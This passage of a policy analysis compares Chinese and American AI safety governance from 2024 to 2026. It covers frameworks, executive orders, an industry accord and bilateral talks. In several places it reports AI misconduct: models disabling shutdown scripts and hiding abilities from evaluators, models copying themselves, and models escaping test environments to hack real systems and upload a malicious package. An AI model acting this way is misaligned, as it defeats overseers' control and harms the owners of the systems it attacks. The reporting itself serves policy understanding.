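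In version 2.0, from September 2025, TC260 described this scenario in more detail, warning that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources, replicate and seek power. The committee also added a principle called "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to a later expert commentary on the regulator's website, this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Version 2.0 also covered misuse, including the danger that AI would spread the knowledge needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

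In version 3.0, published a year later on 14 September 2026, the committee cites industry reports that models have already disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, hidden their abilities from evaluators and broken into real systems outside their test environment. It also writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The committee calls for research into internationally agreed principles on catastrophic risks and adds an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

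None of the framework's three versions is binding. But in an interview with state television, published as CCTV News's *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026), law professor Wen Yuheng said regulators can use the new version as a "ruler" to measure companies against. He added that companies that follow it may also win more trust from customers. A Chinese company that needs the regulator's approval for its next product has good reason to take the framework seriously.

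In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and other departments also issued guidelines for agents. The departments want developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing agents' improper actions, and they name "operational loss of control" as a risk. They also want users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines are more practical than a warning about self-aware machines, and they suit a country that plans to put agents into most of its economy.

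| Text | Main demand | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Public services that could sway opinion must pass an assessment and register | Binding |
| National standard on generative AI (2025) | Tests of training data, answers and refusals | Formally recommended, but regulators expect it |
| Labelling measures (2025) | Visible and hidden labels on AI content | Binding |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | The state should support AI and monitor its risks | Binding law, but few specific duties on AI developers |
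| Agent guidelines (2026) | Detect, stop and reverse improper actions | Guidance |
| Safety frameworks 1.0 to 3.0 (2024–2026) | Prepare for a wide range of risks, including loss of control | Advisory |
| General AI law | Still to come | None yet |

### How loss of control reached Xi's speeches

Chinese leaders have talked about controlling AI since at least 2018, when Xi told the Politburo that it must be "safe, reliable and controllable". People's Daily's *Safeguarding High-Quality AI Development with High-Level Security* (2026) still quotes from that speech. "Controllable" could mean many things, including that China doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. The more specific wording, that AI should always remain under human control, predates Beijing's 2026 talks with Washington. It appeared in ethical norms from a government expert committee in 2021 and again in the Global AI Governance Initiative,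 which China launched in October 2023.

Xi gave the idea much more prominence at the World AI Conference in July 2026. He asked how people should live with machines that begin to think, and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, according to People's Daily's *Building the People's Line of Defence for Cybersecurity in the Intelligent Age* (2026). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would "always remain under human control". Two months later, TC260 copied this passage almost word for word into the loss-of-control principle of its new framework, and Zhang quoted it in December. Chinese institutions repeat a phrase once the leader has used it, so the number of documents containing it is poor evidence of how many officials worry about the problem.

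Xi repeated the message beside Trump at the White House on 24 September, saying the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump had written earlier that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". When they met in Shenzhen in November, Xi again called for human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xi didn't propose a limit on training at either meeting, and because Trump opposed curbs, Xi's calls for human control committed him to very little.

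Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a long essay, *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, under the name Qing Yuan (2026). The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. The term usually means a rapid rise in ability as AI systems improve themselves, though some Chinese readers take it more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence.

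Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), who reports Sheehan's view in *Trump on superintelligence*, adds that some readers may see the essay as the journal's opinion, not a change of policy. Both can be right, because Sheehan's claim is about the wording and the outlet. *Qiushi*'s editors are very unlikely to print a warning of human extinction that the leadership finds unacceptable, but printing it is not an order to regulators.

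The extinction warning takes up one sentence of a much longer essay. Qing Yuan also discusses faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and military software that leaves commanders less time to think. The essay criticises unnamed countries for repeatedly imposing export controls and says that industry needs room to experiment. Because trust between the major powers is low, Qing Yuan would begin cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. Disaster relief does little to keep a frontier model under control, so the proposal suggests that preventing extinction is not China's first priority.

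### What developers and institutes do

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed AI Safety Commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for dangerous behaviour before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about risks and support research on frontier safety. In May 2024, Zhipu had been the only Chinese company among the first to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Both pledges are voluntary. The domestic one brought in many more Chinese companies, but it doesn't include a promise to name a level of danger at which they would stop.

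In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a risk-management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" beyond which a risk is unacceptable. If a model crosses a yellow line, its developer should add safeguards and control its deployment. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment until the risk has fallen.

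The laboratory's researchers then tested recent Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and AI research without human control. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. These results are well over a year old, and models have become much better at hacking since then.

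In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open-weight models software tools and told them to make working copies of themselves. Meta's Llama model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen model in 90%. In a 2025 follow-up, the team reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves.

The Fudan tests show that the models could copy themselves when asked, but not that they would try to escape on their own. The models also had access to their own weights, which a company would normally protect. Anyone can download an open-weight model and recreate these conditions, though, so the results matter more for China, whose companies publish so many of these models.

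State researchers have since tested the behaviour that worries TC260. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an institute under the industry ministry, tried to reproduce recent cases of AI agents breaking out of tests. Hu Naying, a safety official at the academy, said in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *Warning Signs as AI Oversteps Its Bounds* (2026) that some frontier models exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems under certain conditions. She didn't name the models or give success rates, so outsiders can't compare them.

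Hu acknowledged that China still needs better methods for testing models during development, measuring dangerous autonomous abilities and monitoring models after release. She called for independent tests of highly autonomous models before release, and for companies to carry out the industry's safety commitments. She also cautioned that the recent incidents don't prove that AI is generally out of control or that the models have human-like intentions.

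Chinese companies publish less. According to Lee, DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results. Lee thinks most Chinese developers worry more about breaking content rules than about distant catastrophes. That makes sense for the companies, because a politically embarrassing chatbot can endanger their business now. But Chinese models pose risks too. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, Reuters reported.

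### Real concern or useful language?

In one of the clearest sceptical readings, Lee argues that Chinese officials mostly weigh speed against control, whereas Americans weigh it against safety. She takes "control" to mean the Party's command of information, data and social order. She writes that some people in China work on frontier risk, but that they seem to have far less power than the security and industrial agencies. She also questions whose control Xi means when he calls for human control.

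The binding rules support her reading. A Chinese developer has to test for subversive content before launching a chatbot, but no binding national rule requires a comparable test of whether the model would resist being shut down. Chen's list also supports her reading, as does the habit of pairing warnings about AI with complaints about export controls. The phrase "human control" is also useful in diplomacy because it lets China appear responsible without accepting any particular limit.

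Other evidence suggests that the concern is real. TC260 first warned in detail about AI seeking power two years before the September summit, in a framework written for Chinese companies and regulators as well as foreign readers. The committee has made the warning more concrete each year as new test results have appeared. The state has paid for tests, and its regulators' guidance on AI agents includes ways to stop them. Chinese media have also covered the subject for a domestic audience. In January 2026, People's Daily published Peng and Zeng's *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence* (2026), an interview with Zeng Yi, who runs a Beijing institute for AI safety.

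A Chinese official could be afraid of losing control of AI and still reject a pause proposed by a leading American developer, since it might freeze China in second place. China's refusal to slow down is therefore weaker evidence against real concern than it looks, even though it appears to be the strongest. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

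Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This probably explains why they warn seriously about AI's dangers but still want agents in every factory, since they would expect monitoring, permissions and emergency plans to contain those dangers. The evidence so far suggests that their concern about loss of control is real but ranks below political stability, which already has binding tests, and growth, which has national targets.

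The two motives can also lead to the same tools. A regulator that can trace an agent's actions and shut it down could do so to an agent attacking a power grid or to one spreading banned news. A foreign government worried about the power grid would find the tool useful whichever motive produced it, but the motive would matter a great deal to a Chinese journalist.

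## The American case for staying ahead and guarding the strongest models

The US government began with the aim of beating China at AI. It started taking guardrails seriously only in 2026, after American models had become good enough at hacking to alarm banks.

### Winning the race

The White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), better known as the AI Action Plan, set out the administration's aim in July 2025. In its opening statement, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a matter of national security. The plan predicted that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's technical standards and gain economic and military advantages. It called for faster innovation, more data centres and power to run them, and American leadership in AI diplomacy and security.

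Much of the plan concerns removing rules. On his first day back in office, Trump had already revoked an order by President Joe Biden that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. The Action Plan told agencies to look for other federal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws before giving that state certain federal funds.

The planners still asked CAISI, the testing centre in the Department of Commerce, to work with developers on evaluating frontier models for national-security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers didn't have to take part. Federal testing makes sense even for a government that dislikes regulation, because federal experts hold classified knowledge about weapons that a private company can't easily get.

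### What Mythos changed

Anthropic's Mythos made the risk much harder to treat as a side issue. Lawder reported for Reuters that by mid-May 2026 the model had exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and that banks and other companies were urgently repairing them. Officials worried that criminals or terrorists could use such a model to disrupt financial markets. The Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to make sure they fixed the flaws, and planned to do the same with regional and community banks. This helps explain why Treasury Secretary Bessent became a leading official on AI risk.

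Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected partners, but Bessent expected similar jumps in ability from Google and OpenAI, so one company's restrictions could only delay wider access to models this capable.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on the problem on 21 May. He called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump explained that day that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). He signed a weaker version in private on 2 June.

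The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following procedure:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, helps develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Its director decides which models are strong enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
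3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers do.

The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. A separate part of the order creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse where government and industry work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Federal agencies are also supposed to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, sometimes including the frontier models themselves.

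Under the order, only cyber ability counts towards the threshold for a dangerous model, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify. Trump gave the NSA the decision on which models qualify, while the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, is only consulted. Outsiders can't see the tests or the threshold.

Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). On 9 September, a group of advocates was still asking Trump to publish it, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Keeping hacking tests secret makes sense, since a published test could help attackers or let developers train a model to pass. There seems to be much less reason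 to keep secret the terms on which companies deal with the government.

Trump's order sets no penalty for developers that ignore the framework, and it includes a clause against reading it as a licensing or approval scheme. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) nonetheless suggests that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules, and notes that the framework could become the basis for firmer federal oversight. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment.

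Anthropic has since made restricted access routine. In November 2026 it released one underlying model under two names, as explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

### When the models did the hacking

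The June order is mostly about people who misuse a model, but over the summer, American developers disclosed that their own models had broken into real systems during tests.

Anthropic reported four such cases between 30 July and 9 September. Its testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

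OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models for other developers. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI had ignored security concerns its staff raised months earlier, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Meta also disclosed a testing incident, and Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered real companies' systems.

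These incidents showed that a model could do real damage before its developer released it. A 30-day government review shortly before release would come too late to prevent that. None of the incidents involved an AI that nobody could stop, and better-isolated test environments would probably have prevented at least some of them.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign. The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures.

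*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to. The first is a set of internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor makes its own assessment. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives reports from everyone involved.

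The American accord is broader than the June order, which was mainly about cyber ability. It also applies earlier in a model's development than China's main AI rule, which exempts models that a company develops without offering them to the public. On paper, the accord therefore covers the stage at which the summer's incidents happened. Unlike the Chinese rule, however, it is not binding on companies.

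The accord had no dates at first, but in early December the six companies agreed on some deadlines with the Super Intelligence Force, the group of senior officials that Trump set up in October. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

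The deadlines are in a slightly odd order, because a company may hire its auditor a month before settling the standards the auditor will check. Each company also picks and pays its own auditor. Public companies do the same with the accountants who audit their books, but those accountants must meet professional standards backed by law, and AI auditing has nothing as mature. Several companies had already taken some of the promised measures in some form, or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

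Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it. A company that missed every deadline would mainly risk embarrassment and a push for stricter rules. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time. A company that falsely advertised a completed audit might also face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against firms that deceive consumers. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the Super Intelligence Force, but Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

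| Measure | What it asks of developers | Who checks | If a firm does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Work with the government on tests for national-security risks | CAISI | No penalty |
| Executive order (June 2026) | Give the government early access to models with the strongest cyber abilities | NSA and other agencies | No penalty, and no licence to lose |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside audit and board oversight | The company's staff, the auditor it hires and its board | No legal penalty under the accord |
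| Sanders-Casar bill (September 2026) | Don't build superintelligence or systems with listed "precursor" traits | The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Nothing unless Congress passes it |

American developers face some binding rules, but these come from the states. California requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, with fines for violations. New York has also passed a frontier-model law. The Trump administration wants fewer state rules. In December 2025 Trump signed an order on overriding state AI laws, and Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) links it to the June order. The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

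### Bessent's argument from strength

Bessent has given the clearest official reason for combining the race with guardrails. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he said the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" about AI "because we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He doubted the talks would be happening if China were that far ahead. The immediate aim was to ensure that non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists, "don't get a hold of these models". He expected Washington to start from "US best practices, US values" and "then roll those out to the world", according to The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026).

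The core of the argument is sensible. If the most dangerous models are American, then American companies and officials can decide who gets them first and write the first safety practices. China has reason to listen because it wants to know what capabilities to expect. Neither government gains if a gang uses a model to empty bank accounts or shut down a hospital, and gangs are harder to deter than states.

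Bessent's reading of Chinese motives is less convincing. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, had been warning about AI that seeks power since 2024, long before Mythos, so an American lead can't be the only reason Beijing is interested in the talks. If the talks do depend on that lead, Beijing could lose its reason to continue them once China catches up.

Chinese laboratories are only months behind and publish many of their models' weights, so limiting access to an American model can't keep a given ability away from criminals for long. This is a good reason for Bessent to want talks, because Washington would have less need of Chinese cooperation if American companies could keep dangerous abilities to themselves indefinitely.

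Restricting access can also hurt defenders. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models against the attack by OpenAI's models, but the American models' safeguards blocked the requests. The team used an open Chinese model instead, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The June order's trusted-partner scheme is meant to get strong models to defenders, but it will help only those the government and the developer have already chosen, and it is hard to predict who will be attacked next.

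By November, Bessent was giving wider reasons. In a speech ahead of the Shenzhen summit, he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between them. Bessent treats the guardrails as part of competing with China and hasn't proposed slowing American companies down.

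### Trump's reluctance

Trump agrees that the US is ahead, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said on 29 September about cooperating with China, a few days after he and Xi agreed on the incident channel.

He had told the UN General Assembly earlier that month that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his meeting with Xi, he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. He rejected global regulation again in Shenzhen in November. At a summit in India in February, his science adviser, Kratsios, had already rejected global governance of AI in favour of national "AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

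The case for relying on the Justice Department is better than the slogan makes it sound. Breaking into computers, fraud and identity theft are already crimes, and the June order tells the attorney general to prioritise cases in which people use AI to commit them. Prosecutors can punish the few people who do harm without slowing everyone else. Trump also told reporters that frontier models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. Government inspectors might well miss what the developers' own engineers would notice. A lot of money is also at stake, since spending on data centres has sped up economic growth and lifted share prices.

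But prosecutors usually act after the damage is done, and many attackers live in countries that won't extradite them. Criminal law also tends to require a person who meant to break in. If a model breaks in during a badly configured test, it isn't obvious whom to charge. OpenAI already faces a class-action lawsuit in California over the Hugging Face incident, and the plaintiffs argue that the model's autonomy is no defence for the company. If they win, developers will have a strong financial reason to contain their models, though only because some people have already suffered a breach. The complexity of the models is also a better reason to bring in expert auditors than to do without them.

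Trump seems to object mainly to limits that governments impose, and to accept those that companies adopt themselves. That would explain why he signed the accord on the same day he promised that the government wouldn't support calls for "guardrails". He called the accord proof of "tremendous self-policing".

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes this approach as a path towards an industry standard but notes that it leaves questions open. Companies can update such a standard faster than Congress can amend a law. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, is sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing and expects hacking incidents to have greater consequences as models improve.

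The people around the table also disagreed about what they had signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety and treated the matter as settled. Anthropic's Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the accord only "a start".

### The fear that any limit helps China

Some officials and advisers oppose even modest limits because they think China will gain from every delay. Trump has said the race has a winner and a loser, with no "second place". He also said the Super Intelligence Force would ensure that America "continues to lead the World" and would protect Americans' interests, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

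This argument is strongest when the lead is small. If Chinese laboratories are six months behind, the 90-day window in earlier drafts of the June order would have equaled half the American lead, and several such delays in a row could let a Chinese company reach customers first. Rules also tend to expand. A voluntary review might become compulsory, and companies might avoid research that could trigger it.

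However, while the government reviews a model before release, the developer can still run its own safety tests and train the next model. Under the actual order, the review period is also voluntary, lasts at most 30 days and applies only to models with unusual cyber abilities. Even a company worried about China could accept a few weeks' wait if it let banks patch their software first.

Leading developers don't always treat speed as essential. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model". One company's choices are weak evidence about a contest between countries, and Altman had reason to want to look careful after the Hugging Face hack. Still, OpenAI's choices make it harder to argue that a short delay is always ruinous. The fear of helping China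 is a stronger objection to a long pause that binds only American companies.

### Congress and the proposed ban

Some members of Congress want that kind of pause. Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligence, ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would be a priority for the next Congress.

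Supporters of binding limits can quote the companies. In a leaked document for investors, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing how the company could become worth more than $2 trillion. If a company believes both things, it has a strong incentive to continue and can't easily stop alone, because a rival would take its customers. A law would bind all American developers at once. The warnings that OpenAI's executives reportedly ignored also suggest that internal checks can fail when they conflict with a launch.

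One serious objection to a ban is that nobody has an agreed test for superintelligence. Reason argues that the list of precursor traits would catch AI systems that people already use. If lawmakers defined the traits more tightly, developers might design around them. The other objection is that an American law can't stop a laboratory in Hangzhou. A ban would therefore be safest with a matching Chinese commitment, but China's foreign ministry has already dismissed Amodei's much milder idea of pacing the frontier. Casar's narrower ban would be easier to defend, since it targets the activity most likely to make progress too fast to supervise. But Congress would still have to decide how much automation is too much, because AI already does a growing share of research at the leading laboratories.

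Most proposals in Congress are less drastic. In early June 2026, members of both parties circulated a draft that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force, and that consensus was "elusive". A law with fixed technical thresholds can indeed be out of date before it takes effect. Lawmakers could avoid some of this by instead requiring companies, for example, to report incidents or pay for damage. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues for "robust legal liability", along with regulation and changes to the competitive pressures that push companies into unsafe decisions. Liability wouldn't require Congress to predict the next model's abilities, though it may not deter a company from taking a risk so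 large that it could never pay for the harm.

### The US wants diffusion too

American policy addresses the adoption of AI as well as the frontier. The Action Plan says that slow adoption, especially in large and established organisations, is holding back the benefits of AI more than any shortage of models. It proposes places where companies could try out AI under lighter rules, along with training for workers and wider use in government. Parts of the plan resemble Jeffrey Ding's work on the diffusion of technology.

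The US government has begun to use AI in its own services. On the morning of the accord, Trump unveiled America.gov, a chatbot that helps people find their way around federal services. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it could soon let people apply for a first passport entirely online. Chinese officials would list this sort of everyday use under AI Plus. Unlike Beijing, the White House hasn't set a target for the share of people who should be using AI agents by 2030, and it mostly leaves the pace of adoption to companies and their customers.

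That makes AI diffusion in the United States vulnerable to public opinion. People in both parties have opposed new data centres near their homes, and Trump said the companies had agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs.

Abroad, the administration wants allies to buy American AI, including chips, models and applications, while it limits the sale of advanced chips to China. At the summit in India, Kratsios presented these exports as a way for countries to gain "sovereign" AI. China makes much the same promise with open weights and WAICO. A health ministry in Jakarta might well be offered both free Chinese models, for which it would have to find computing power, and a paid American package that includes chips.

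## What the two governments have agreed since 2024

Between May 2024 and November 2026, China and the United States agreed on a principle about nuclear weapons, a dialogue on AI and a plan for an incident channel. None of the published texts requires either government or any company to change how it builds or uses AI.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to start them when they met in California six months earlier. The talks produced no joint statement, joint project or new rules, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs. In separate accounts, the American government called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese government called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

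The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, including export controls on chips. They also disagreed about who should write global rules. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role, while the US spoke more loosely of building a "global consensus".

The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American team. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, supported by the science ministry, the industry ministry, the NDRC and the Cyberspace Administration. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, and that Washington saw them as a matter of national security.

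Biden and Xi met for the last time in November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The White House announced that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike.

The Lima statement is the clearest agreement the two countries have made about AI, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the software that informs that decision. A president with ten minutes to respond to a false missile warning from an AI system would still meet the statement's standard of human control. The promise was probably easy to make, since neither government had shown any wish to hand its nuclear launch decisions to a machine.

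### Beijing, May 2026

After Trump returned to office in 2025, the two governments bargained mostly over chips and computing power, and Washington showed little interest in reviving the AI safety talks until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, told reporters that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI.

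The White House had still not formally announced any AI dialogue when Geopolitechs compared the two sides' accounts, two days after the White House published its fact sheet on the visit. The American confirmation came from television interviews. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails. He said these were "a little hard" for competitors to agree on, but that "we want to have some guardrails". Bessent went further and told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices.

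The accounts of the May summit differed on other subjects too. The White House wrote in its fact sheet that the presidents agreed Iran can't have a nuclear weapon and confirmed a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea. China affirmed neither in its statements, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity" that let Washington advertise deals and Beijing advertise a doctrine. It is therefore safer to treat an agreement reported by only one government as that government's claim until the other confirms it.

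### New York, 20 September

Four days before Xi was due at the White House, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system*). Bessent told reporters that he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

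He presented the mechanism as a line of communication, not a treaty. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Greer said the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported that the Americans also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. None of this appeared in the AI passages the two governments published later that week.

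Chinese accounts of the talks were vaguer. Li called them "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. Xinhua listed AI among the topics without mentioning the American proposal. On 24 September, a commerce ministry spokesperson said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

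That remark explains why both governments announced a new dialogue in the summit texts but also gave a date for the "next" exchange. The first was apparently in New York. The Chinese commerce ministry seems to have left the Geneva talks out of its count because they took place outside the trade mechanism.

### The Washington texts

For most of Xi's visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, it looked as if AI would be left out of the results. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the presidents had finished their summit without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its fact sheet late that night. The Chinese government published its list of eight outcomes the next day, and AI is seventh on it.

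The table below compares the AI passages, using the American wording quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) and the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
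| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
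| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Nothing |

The passages are so similar that officials almost certainly drafted them together. The only substantive disagreement is over the name, since the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and doesn't mention any agreement to say "super intelligence".

China's state media have since translated Trump's term without adopting it. In its Chinese-language report on the Shenzhen meeting in November, Xinhua reported that Trump hoped for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" (*chaoji zhineng*). In the same report, Xi uses the ordinary Chinese word for AI.

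This does little harm as long as "SI" legally means AI in the United States. But if Washington narrowed the legal definition to cover only very capable systems, "SI incident" and "AI incident" would no longer mean the same thing, and the two governments would have agreed to different channels.

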